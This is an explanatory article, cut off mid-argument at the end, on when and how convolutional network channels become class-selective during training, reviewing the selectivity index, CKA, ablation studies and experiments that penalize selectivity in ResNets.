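# When units and channels become selective during the training of convolutional networks

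## What a channel is and how its development is followed

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images into classes by passing them through layers of small filters. The filters begin as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them until the network's answers agree with the labels people have given to a large collection of photographs. In a trained network, many filters have recognizable roles. Some respond to edges at a particular angle, others to a texture, a dog's face or a single class of object. A unit (a filter together with its responses) is selective if it responds much more strongly to some images than to others.

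This kind of selectivity develops during training, and researchers can follow it by saving copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, at any point and examining them later. They can use checkpoints to study whether units take on their roles suddenly or gradually. They can also test whether the checkpoints match the mathematical theory of much simpler, two-layer networks, which predicts that interchangeable units stay alike for a while and then specialize.

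### From an image to a channel

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) calls "channels". A convolutional layer also produces grids of numbers, so these are called channels too.

A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three, with one such grid for every channel of the input. Convolution means laying the filter over a patch of the image, multiplying each number in the patch by the weight on top of it, adding up the products and writing down the sum, then moving the filter along and doing it again. For filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ the sum is

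$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

where $x_c$ is input channel $c$, $w_k$ holds the filter's weights and $b_k$ is a constant that training also adjusts.

For example, a three-by-three filter on a greyscale image might have −1, 0, +1 in every row and $b_k = 0$. The sum is 3 over a patch that is dark on the left (0) and bright on the right (1), 0 over a patch of even brightness, and −3 over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right. The network then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The filter now gives 3 for an edge that runs from dark to bright and 0 for the reverse, so it is already slightly selective.

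Sliding one filter over the whole image produces a map of responses. The filter and its map together are called a channel, or unit. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) uses "filters", "channels", "neurons" and "units" interchangeably, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) calls its channels units or neurons. Researchers usually average a map over its positions to get one number per image.

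### Layers and residual connections

The next layer takes these maps as its input, so its filters combine the responses of all the channels below. A filter that adds a horizontal-edge channel to a vertical-edge channel can respond to corners. Without the ReLU, any stack of convolutions would reduce to a single linear operation, and adding layers would gain nothing. Each further layer also draws on a larger part of the image. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) examined a trained network called VGG-M. Across its five convolutional layers, the patch behind a single response grows from 7 pixels across to 27, 75, 107 and finally 139. They found oriented edges in the first layer, textures, blobs and bars in the second, and more complex things such as dog faces, cars and flowers in later layers. The network's last layer weights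 the deepest responses and combines them into a score for each class.

Adding layers does not always help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain stacks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The deeper network did worse, with an error of 28.54% against 27.94%. It did worse on its own training images too, so overfitting was not the cause. Their remedy was the residual connection, also called a skip connection. A block of two or three layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input $x$, and the network passes on

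$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(F(x) + x)$$

instead of $F(x)$ alone. With this change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. Networks of this design go by the name of ResNet plus the number of layers: ResNet-50 and ResNet-20 supply much of the evidence on how selectivity develops.

A residual connection adds each channel of a block's input to the same-numbered channel of its output, so a response from an early layer can reach a late one almost unaltered. After the addition, a channel holds a sum of outputs from several blocks, so strictly speaking, only inside a block does each channel hold the output of a single filter.

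### Random start, small steps

Before training, the program gives every weight a random value, a step with the name of initialization. The randomness is necessary. Suppose two filters in a layer began with the same weights, and the layer above also weighed their maps the same. Every later adjustment would then be the same for both, and they would remain copies of each other for good. Random values break the tie without anyone having chosen which filter will do what. (The two-layer theory is largely about what happens when the tie is only barely broken.)

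Training then proceeds by gradient descent. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct classes low probability. It works out for each weight $w$ how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

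The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. He and colleagues began at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten whenever the error stopped falling. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. An iteration is one update on one batch, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

### Why an index works within a run and fails across runs

The program stores a layer's filters in a fixed order, so each has a number. Training updates a filter's weights but does not change its number, so unit 138 in one checkpoint is the same filter as unit 138 in the next, after further updates. Zhou, Bau and colleagues relied on this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) to follow six numbered units of one network through training.

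Between two separate training runs the number means nothing. If one swaps two units of a layer and rearranges the weights of the next layer to match, the network computes exactly the same function. For a layer with weights $W_1$, a following layer with weights $W_2$ and any reordering $P$,

$$W_2 P^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of such reorderings for a ResNet-50 at about 10 to the power 55,109. Only the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws, determines which of these equivalent orderings a run ends up with. Unit 138 of a second run has no more in common with unit 138 of the first than with any of its neighbours.

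Li and colleagues trained four networks modelled on AlexNet from different random starts, then correlated every channel's responses in one network with every channel's responses in another. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84% on ImageNet. Many channels had a close match in the other network, but some had none. In the first layer, the best-matched channels correlated almost perfectly and the worst only at about 0.3. A claim such as "unit 138 becomes a mountain detector" therefore applies only to one run. To test whether a pattern repeats across runs, researchers must either match channels by their responses or compare whole populations of channels, for instance by the average selectivity of a layer.

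There is also some indirect evidence that units do not exchange roles during a run. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found the best matching between their units at the end of training. They then applied the same matching to earlier checkpoints of both runs and blended the weights of each pair. Blending two finished but unmatched networks raised the error by around 70 percentage points at worst. With the matching from the end of training, the rise was only 3 to 8 points at every checkpoint they tested. If the units of one run had exchanged roles halfway through, this matching should have failed on the checkpoints before the exchange. The test is weak for the very first updates, because both networks are then close to guessing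 and blending them cannot raise the error much.

A channel's index refers to the same filter throughout training, but what that filter responds to may change.

### How selective, selective for what, and does it matter

The statement that a unit "has become selective" involves three different questions, and treating the answer to one as the answer to another causes much confusion.

A unit's selectivity can be expressed as a number, such as the class selectivity index of Ranadive and colleagues, which compares the unit's average response to the class that activates it most with its average response to all the other classes. Rafegas and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which depends on how few classes account for most of a unit's strongest responses. The two indices may rank units in different orders.

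Neither class index shows what a unit is selective for. A unit that responds to stripes, whether on zebras or deckchairs, may score low on both indices and still have a clear role. The class a unit responds to most could also change between two checkpoints while its index stays the same. Determining what a unit is selective for requires a description of its role, for instance the labels that Zhou and colleagues assign by comparing the regions where a unit responds most with regions that people have marked as sky, wheel or dog.

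Neither answer shows whether the network uses the unit. The usual test is ablation, which sets the unit's output to zero and measures how much accuracy falls. In fully trained ResNet-50s, Ranadive and colleagues found that removing the most class-selective channels first reduced accuracy less than removing channels in random order, in all but the last of the network's four groups of layers. High selectivity is therefore poor evidence that a channel is important. However, a unit may look dispensable under ablation only because another unit does the same job.

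Single channels are worth studying because training lines concepts up with them far more often than with arbitrary blends of channels, even though the network could spread the same information over all of them. Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of an AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector among the units fell by 80%. But the alignment did little for accuracy. In a related test, they retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet on rotated responses and reached 51.7%, against 51.9% for the same retraining without rotation. A unit's role therefore reflects how the network arranges its information, and the network may classify just as well with another arrangement.

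### Iterations, epochs and the gaps between checkpoints

Some researchers date events in iterations and others in epochs, and the exchange rate depends on the size of the training set and of the batch. ImageNet's 1.28 million images in batches of 256 make 5,000 iterations per epoch. For Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, give a training set of 2,448,873 images, which at the same batch size makes about 9,566. CIFAR-10 is far smaller. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-20 on it in batches of 128, a common setup, and count 400 iterations to the epoch and 4,000 to ten epochs. (The exact figure for all 50,000 images is 391.)

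| Training set | Images | Batch size | Iterations per epoch | Typical full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 256 | 5,000 | 90 epochs, or 450,000 iterations |
| Places205 | 2,448,873 | 256 | about 9,566 | 300,000 iterations, or about 31 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 128 | about 391 | 160 epochs, or about 62,500 iterations |

"During the first epoch" can therefore mean the first 400 updates or the first 9,500. This matters most for anyone who saves one checkpoint per epoch. Ranadive and colleagues measured selectivity in the untrained network and then after each of 90 epochs on ImageNet, so they have no record of the 5,000 updates between their first two measurements.

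A network can change a lot in that time. In the ResNet-20 of Frankle and colleagues, the weights changed substantially within the first ten iterations, and accuracy reached 55% by iteration 400, close to 80% by iteration 2,000, and 91.5% at the end of training. We can't carry these counts over to ImageNet, which is a harder task with different images and a different batch size, but 2,000 iterations would fit inside the first gap in a once-per-epoch record of ImageNet training. There is more direct evidence from Places205, where one of the six units that Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed was already detecting snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first epoch.

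The spacing of checkpoints thus limits what can be concluded about how suddenly a filter becomes selective. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, met the same limit in a language model. If a filter is random in one checkpoint and selective in the next, the change may have taken fifty updates or all 5,000 between them, and the checkpoints cannot distinguish the two cases. Closer spacing is possible but takes a lot of storage. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or some 100 megabytes per checkpoint, so saving every update of a single ImageNet epoch would fill half a terabyte. For changes that unfold over several epochs, one checkpoint per epoch is enough.

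## How class selectivity rises and falls

Early in training, channels throughout a ResNet-50 come to favour one class of photograph over the others. Within a few epochs, the channels in its early and middle layers lose much of that preference. Ranadive and colleagues recorded this rise and fall in ten networks. They plotted the average class selectivity index, a measure that can be high for reasons that have little to do with classes.

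### Computing the index

Ranadive and colleagues took a channel's average response to each image, after the ReLU. They then averaged these responses within each class and picked out the class with the highest average, the channel's favourite. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean response to the favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ the mean response to all the others, the index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}} + \epsilon}$$

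The constant $\epsilon$, one millionth, only prevents division by zero when a channel never responds. Responses after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0 (the same mean response to every class) to 1 (no response outside one class). A channel with a mean response of 0.9 to its top class and 0.3 to the rest scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Any channel that scores 0.5 has this same threefold ratio between the two means. The ratio is 1.5 at an index of 0.2 and nearly 6 at 0.7.

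Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had already used this formula in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, taking it from earlier work inspired by neuroscience. They liked it partly because it is differentiable, so they could add it to the loss to raise or lower selectivity during training.

Adding a positive constant to all of a channel's responses lowers its index, although doubling them leaves it unchanged. If the channel above responded more strongly by 1 to every image, its means would be 1.9 and 1.3. The gap between them would still be 0.6, but the index would drop to 0.19. In a residual network, each block adds its output to the channel's existing values, so the index can lose most of its value even when the channel's preference for a class is unchanged.

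### What a high score can hide

Leavitt and Morcos warn that a unit with some information about many classes will get a low score. With 1,000 classes, though, "many" has to be very many. Suppose, as an illustration, that a unit responds equally to 10 of 1,000 classes and to nothing else. Its favourite class has a mean of 1, and so do nine of the other 999, which puts the mean of the rest at 0.009 and the index at 0.98. For a unit that responds equally to $k$ of $C$ classes, the index works out at

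$$SI = \frac{C-k}{C+k-2}$$

Roughly 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a unit that responded equally to all dogs and to nothing else would have a class selectivity of about 0.79.

A second invented unit has no class preference. It fires with strength 1 on a random 1% of images and outputs 0 on the rest. ImageNet's validation set, on which Ranadive and colleagues computed their indices, has 50 images per class, so the unit fires on half an image per class on average. But with 1,000 classes, the unit will typically fire on about four of the 50 images in at least one class by chance. Its mean activation is then 0.08 for that class and 0.01 for the rest, which gives an index of 0.78, practically the same as the dog detector's.

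The size of this effect depends on how rarely the unit fires. A unit that fires at random on half of all images would score only about 0.19. So if training makes a channel fire more rarely, its index can rise even though its responses are no more related to class than before.

Other measures handle the two invented units differently. The index of Rafegas and colleagues uses only the $N$ images that excite a unit most, up to 100 of them. It counts the smallest number of classes, $M$, that accounts for a fixed share of the response to those images, and equals $(N-M)/(N-1)$. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several more. Precision is the share of a unit's top 60 images that belong to a single class. Informedness asks how well a threshold on the unit's response separates one class from the rest: it is the fraction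 of that class above the threshold, plus the fraction of all other images below it, minus 1. These are the scores for the two invented units on 50,000 images, with ties broken at random:

| Measure | Responds equally to 10 of 1,000 classes | Fires at random on 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Index of Rafegas and colleagues, counting every class | 0.91 | about 0.05 |
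| Precision in the top 60 images | about 0.16 | about 0.03 |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 0.99 | about 0.07 |

All three alternatives give the random unit a low score, but only precision gives one to the ten-class unit.

The measures also disagree in real networks. Gale and colleagues applied them to a trained AlexNet, using the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. In one of its last layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Even the units with high precision were poor detectors. One unit had an index of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images were monarch butterflies. But it did not respond at all to 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the set. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs.

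That last figure partly reflects how rare monarchs are in the dataset. Even if only 1% of the other photographs had passed the threshold, there would have been about 7,200 of them, far more than the total number of monarchs. Still, "monarch detector" is a poor description of this unit, which probably responds to some feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere.

A shuffled-label control would measure how much of a channel's selectivity index is due to chance. The class labels are randomly reassigned among the images and the index is recomputed. Each channel's responses stay the same, including how rarely it fires, but shuffling removes their link to the classes. The recomputed index is the chance baseline for that channel at that checkpoint. Repeating this at every checkpoint would show how much of a rise or fall comes from the classes.

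Another baseline is the score of an untrained network, whose filters are random. That score reflects luck, but also real differences between classes in colour and brightness, which even random filters can pick up. Ranadive and colleagues have this baseline because their first checkpoint is the untrained network, but they report no shuffled-label control. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, compared random and trained copies of two image encoders, one of them a variant of ResNet-50, and found much stronger class differences in the trained ones. They used another measure of selectivity and looked only at the start and end of training. Luck probably does not explain the whole early rise, since the network is learning to tell the classes apart at the same time. But it could explain a considerable share, and the published curves do not separate it out.

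### The first epochs of a ResNet-50

Ranadive and colleagues trained their ten networks for 90 epochs on ImageNet, each from a different random start. At every checkpoint, they computed the index for every channel at the output of every block, then averaged it within each of the network's four groups of blocks, which they call modules 4 to 7. The modules have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 output channels, respectively.

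Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6 it then fell quickly over about three to five epochs and moved slowly towards a settled level for the rest of training. Module 7 showed no substantial fall. The settled levels were about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. At the average level in modules 4 and 5, a channel responds between one and a half and two times as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the rest. These levels are not far above 0.19, the selectivity of a unit that fires at random on half of all images. Real channels respond in degrees instead of switching on and off, so their chance level is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

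It makes sense that module 7 stays selective, because it feeds the class scores directly, and a channel that responds to only a few classes is useful there. Within modules 6 and 7, later blocks were also more selective than earlier ones. In module 4, earlier blocks were more selective, and in module 5 the blocks ended up about equally selective.

To track changes within the first epoch, Ranadive and colleagues also kept a separate record, saving a network after every 1,000 batches of 128 images. By 2,000 batches, when the network had seen 256,000 images, or a fifth of the training set, the index had already risen in every module. Selectivity was most prominent in the first few thousand batches and then began to settle. The rise is very abrupt relative to a 90-epoch run, though it still spans a couple of thousand updates to each filter.

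The later fall is harder to interpret. Channels may lose their preference for a class, but average selectivity would also fall if channels responded more strongly to every image, as in the example with the added constant, or if they fired more often and chance contributed less to their measured selectivity. Plotting the two means separately would test for stronger responses to every image, and shuffling the labels would test for a smaller contribution from chance.

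A module's average selectivity also doesn't show how individual channels change. The same fall could come from every channel losing half its selectivity or from half the channels losing all of it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons in models of increasing size, separating those with a close match in another, independently trained model from those without. For one family of vision models, a language model judged whether each neuron's top 20 images shared a single coherent feature. As model size increased, the proportion that passed rose among the matched neurons and fell among the rest. An average over all the neurons would have hidden these opposite trends. The study varied model size, not training length, and its networks were not convolutional, so it is an open question whether the channels of a ResNet-50 divide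 in this way.

### Is the early network nearly linear?

It is odd that early layers should favour classes at all, since their usual job is to detect edges and textures. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network starts out close to linear. In a linear network the layers have no separate jobs. All of them can then learn crude class features together, and the later layers can simply use the ones that appear in the early layers, which reach them through the skip connections. On this account the class-selective channels are a shortcut, good enough for the first gains in accuracy. What remains of them in a finished network is a leftover from that stage. (Whether the network needs them while the shortcut lasts is a separate question, which Ranadive and colleagues tested by ablation and by penalizing selectivity.)

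Their evidence for near-linearity is a measure of how similar two layers are. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks under the name of centered kernel alignment, or CKA. One runs the same images through both layers and writes the responses into two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each image and a column for each channel. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes

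$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top line adds up the squared covariances between every channel of one layer and every channel of the other, and the bottom line keeps the result between 0 and 1. Another way to read the formula is that each layer makes some pairs of images look alike and others different, and CKA is high when two layers agree about which pairs are alike. The channels need not correspond one to one. Rotating the responses of a layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes nothing.

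In six of their runs, Ranadive and colleagues found that CKA between module 4 and every later part of the network was high during the first few epochs, then dropped and stayed low for the rest of training. The timing resembles that of selectivity, and they take the high values as a sign that the network is close to linear.

CKA does not measure linearity, however. A linear layer can have a low CKA with its input, and a nonlinear layer can have a high one. For example, if the input has 100 uncorrelated channels of equal strength and a linear layer passes on just one of them, the CKA between the layer's input and output is 0.1. So the later drop need not mean that the network became less linear.

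High CKA values can also mislead, because CKA gives most weight to the strongest pattern of variation in each layer, its first principal component. Suppose that in each of two layers one component has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1 each. If the strong components match and the others have nothing in common, half the variance in each layer is unrelated to the other layer, yet CKA is 0.91. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that long runs of layers in large ResNets had very high CKA with each other, and that most of this similarity vanished when they removed the first component.

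In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) later traced the effect to a small group of images that shared some simple property, such as a blue background in one run and a white one in another. Leaving out the 10% of images with the strongest effect removed the pattern in all three networks they tested this way. The pattern appeared early in training, but the images responsible for it kept changing. It only partly parallels the ResNet-50 result, because it arises in networks that are large for their training set and lasts until the end of training, whereas the similarity that Ranadive and colleagues measured fades within a few epochs.

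Layers can also resemble each other because they all still reflect the pixels. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two networks by adding strong random noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a copy trained further on the test data's domain, although the second pair should have had much more in common. Images with similar pixels remain similar after a layer or so of almost any filters. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the similarity already present in the pixels, the CKA fell to 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the other. They compared two networks rather than two layers of one, but the same correction would be worth making here, since a network early in training has had little time to move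 away from its input.

Some independent evidence favours the near-linear account. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) shows that batch normalization, a standard step that rescales a layer's responses, makes what a block adds small at the start of training. The addition is smaller than what the skip connection carries by a factor of about the square root of the network's depth, so the block passes on its input nearly unchanged. That input has already been through a ReLU and contains no negative numbers, so the next ReLU has little to remove. Everything between module 4 and module 7 could then be close to linear. ResNet-50 has only 16 blocks, though, so the factor would be about four at most and the approximation would be rough.

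*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) tests linearity more directly, by comparing a network's answers with those of a linear classifier on two-class problems, using small training steps. The linear classifier accounted for most of what the network got right until the network became as accurate as the linear classifier. But a linear classifier does badly on ImageNet, so a linear phase defined this way probably ends very early there, while selectivity in modules 4 to 6 takes several epochs to fall.

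A ReLU network is not exactly linear even at the start of training. It divides the space of possible images into regions and is linear only within each one. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) counts these regions in networks trained on handwritten digits. Along a straight line through the space, the number of regions is already proportional to the number of neurons before training. The number dips slightly early in training and then climbs.

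High selectivity is also hard to reconcile with a fully linear network. To score near 1, a channel has to be close to zero on almost every image outside the class it responds to most, and the ReLU produces those zeros. Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for a two-layer network with two classes. With ReLUs, many units came to respond to one class and not the other, and this asymmetry disappeared when they replaced the ReLUs with a linear function. The account makes more sense if the path from the pixels to module 4 is non-linear and only the path from there to the output is nearly linear.

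One could test this version with the existing checkpoints by finding the linear map that best predicts module 7's averaged responses from module 4's, and then measuring how well the map predicts those responses for new images. The 50,000 validation images would be plenty for 256 input channels. A close fit in the first epochs and a poor one later would be much better evidence than CKA.

### Smaller and plainer networks

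Ranadive and colleagues repeated the measurement in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Class selectivity in each module settled at about the same level as in ResNet-50. But the early rise appeared only in modules 6 and 7, not in modules 4 and 5, where early class selectivity most needs explaining.

This is hard to explain on the near-linear account. A shallower network has fewer non-linear steps between module 4 and the output, so a class feature in module 4 should be at least as easy to use as in a deeper network. Ranadive and colleagues point out that the smaller networks have fewer channels as well as fewer layers. Module 4 has 64 output channels in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, compared with 256 in ResNet-50, and 64 channels may leave little room for features that serve only one of the 1,000 classes. Training a ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of channels would separate the effects of width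 and depth.

There is little evidence from outside this family of networks. Leavitt and Morcos computed the index in a network without skip connections, similar to VGG-16, but they studied the effects of penalizing selectivity, not when it develops. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2023) describes a reversal during training that may be related. However, that reversal concerns the cloud of responses that each class produces in a layer, which can change shape without any single channel becoming more or less selective. Nobody appears to have published the epoch-by-epoch curve for a plain convolutional network. If the shortcut runs through the skip connections, the early layers of such a network should show a much weaker rise.

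## Whether the network needs its early class-selective units

Experiments on trained networks suggest that a network can learn without its early class-selective channels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, set units of trained networks to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was only weakly related to the rise in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than unselective ones.

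It is puzzling, then, that training produces selective units. They might be useful early in training and unnecessary later, but ablating them in a finished network can't test that.

### What ablation can and cannot test

The link between selectivity and importance looks weak partly because of how researchers measure it. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed units cumulatively from fully connected networks, in order of a related selectivity measure. When they ranked all the units of a network together, their result matched that of Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked the units of each layer separately, the more selective units were more important, at least in networks with ReLUs. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears when the groups are pooled. Units in deeper layers tend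 to be more selective, but Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more damage, so pooling the layers hides the trend within each one.

The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from within its early layers, so pooling is not the whole explanation. Redundancy may also matter, since channels that do the same job can make up for the loss of one.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to single classes, because gains on other classes can cancel the losses. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment on an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, in which removing the ten most informative units for a class cut the network's detection of that class by more than 40% on average. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, likewise found that silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than silencing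 random neurons.

The effect of removing a channel also depends on the value that replaces its activity. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average response did more damage than setting them to zero. A channel that is silent for most images often has a high selectivity index, and setting it to zero hardly changes it. Some selective channels may therefore look unimportant merely because they rarely fire.

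Even a perfect ablation would not settle whether a network needs its early class-selective units to learn. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, ablation removes a unit from a network that had it throughout training. It can show that the finished network does not use the unit, but not that the network could have reached the same accuracy without it.

### Ablation at different stages of training

Ranadive and colleagues partly answered this question by repeating the ablation at checkpoints throughout training in ten ResNet-50s. Within each module, they set more and more channels to zero, either starting with the most class-selective or in random order. They rescaled accuracy at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 100 and computed the area under the resulting curve. A small area means accuracy fell quickly as more channels were set to zero.

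In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective channels first did more damage early in training than later. The effect was strongest in module 6 and unclear in module 5. Random removal did about the same damage at every stage, so young networks are not more fragile to channel removal in general.

But in all three modules, random removal did more damage than selective-first removal at every epoch, including when selectivity was at its height. In module 7, next to the output, selective channels were more important throughout. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that high selectivity in modules 4 to 6 is a sign that a channel is relatively dispensable in a finished network, and that this sign is less reliable early in training.

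### A penalty on selectivity

To find out whether a network needs selectivity in order to learn, one has to train it without selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding the class selectivity index to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

Here $SI_u$ is the index of unit $u$, $U_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the wide, deep layers from dominating the result. A negative $\alpha$ makes selectivity raise the loss, so training pushes selectivity down, while a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. With $\alpha = -1$ and an average index of 0.35, the penalty adds 0.35 to the loss.

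Leavitt and Morcos kept the penalty on from the start of training and found that networks could lose most of their selectivity with little effect on performance. They trained the ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and training set | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
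| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about 2 points lower |
| Network similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | 0.5 points lower |
| Network similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. In the ResNet-18, accuracy fell significantly even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the smallest value tested, and dropped to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

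A network trained with the penalty could still have class preferences spread over combinations of channels, even if each channel scored low on its own. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the rotation of each layer's responses that gave the highest selectivity index. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. In most layers, therefore, the penalty reduced selectivity rather than just spreading it across channels.

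These results count somewhat against the idea that networks in general need early selectivity. The ResNet-20 was trained with the penalty from its first update, finished with almost no selectivity, and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy. The published values come from trained networks, so selectivity may have risen briefly before the penalty suppressed it. A task with ten classes may also need less selectivity than one with 1,000.

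### Switching the penalty on early or late

Ranadive and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on ResNet-50s learning ImageNet. They applied it only to modules 4 to 6, with $\alpha = -20$, and varied the starting epoch. They trained five networks for each condition in the main comparison.

When the penalty began at epoch 0, before any training, the early peak in selectivity did not appear, and accuracy on both the training and validation images was lower throughout. When it began at epoch 5, after the peak, the networks did almost as well as networks without a penalty. Starting it at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 also did little harm, so the penalty was harmful mainly when it was active during the first epoch.

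The effect depends on the penalty's strength. At $\alpha = -1$, the starting time made little difference. At $-5$, networks penalized from epoch 0 did worse than those penalized only later in training, and at $-10$ and $-20$ they did much worse. These values do not translate directly to the networks of Leavitt and Morcos, who averaged the index over different layers.

Most of these runs lasted only 20 epochs, so Ranadive and colleagues also trained some networks for longer to see whether the damage was permanent. A network that kept the penalty from epoch 0 had still not caught up after 60 epochs. Another had the penalty for only the first four epochs, and it recovered its lost accuracy by about epoch 20. Together, the runs at $\alpha = -20$ look like this:

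| Penalty in the first epochs | Penalty afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | normal |
| No | Yes | almost normal |
| Yes | No | low at first, recovers by about epoch 20 |
| Yes | Yes | still low at epoch 60 |

The third row is a problem for Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that class selectivity is necessary during a critical period early in training. A critical period normally means a time when a disturbance does damage that later training can't repair, but here ordinary training repaired the damage. Only networks with the penalty both early and late suffered lasting harm.

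The network might still need a period of high selectivity at some point, though not necessarily at the start. Once the penalty ended, selectivity may have risen and fallen as usual, only four epochs late. Plotting the index from that point on would show whether this delayed peak occurs.

Ranadive and colleagues also tried to raise selectivity early in training. With $\alpha$ at +10 or +20 in modules 4 to 6 for the first four epochs, the selectivity index rose close to 1 and the networks performed much worse. Values of +1 and +5 in all four modules were also harmful, whether applied for four epochs or only the first. They take this to mean that a network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity without help. But the same pattern would appear if any strong extra term in the loss disrupted an untrained network, whether it raised or lowered selectivity.

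### The argument for necessity

The case that the network needs its early selectivity has three premises:

1. A strong penalty from epoch 0 prevents the early rise in selectivity.
2. Networks with this penalty end up less accurate, whereas networks that get the same penalty from epoch 1 or later do not.
3. The penalty harms an untrained network only by lowering its selectivity.

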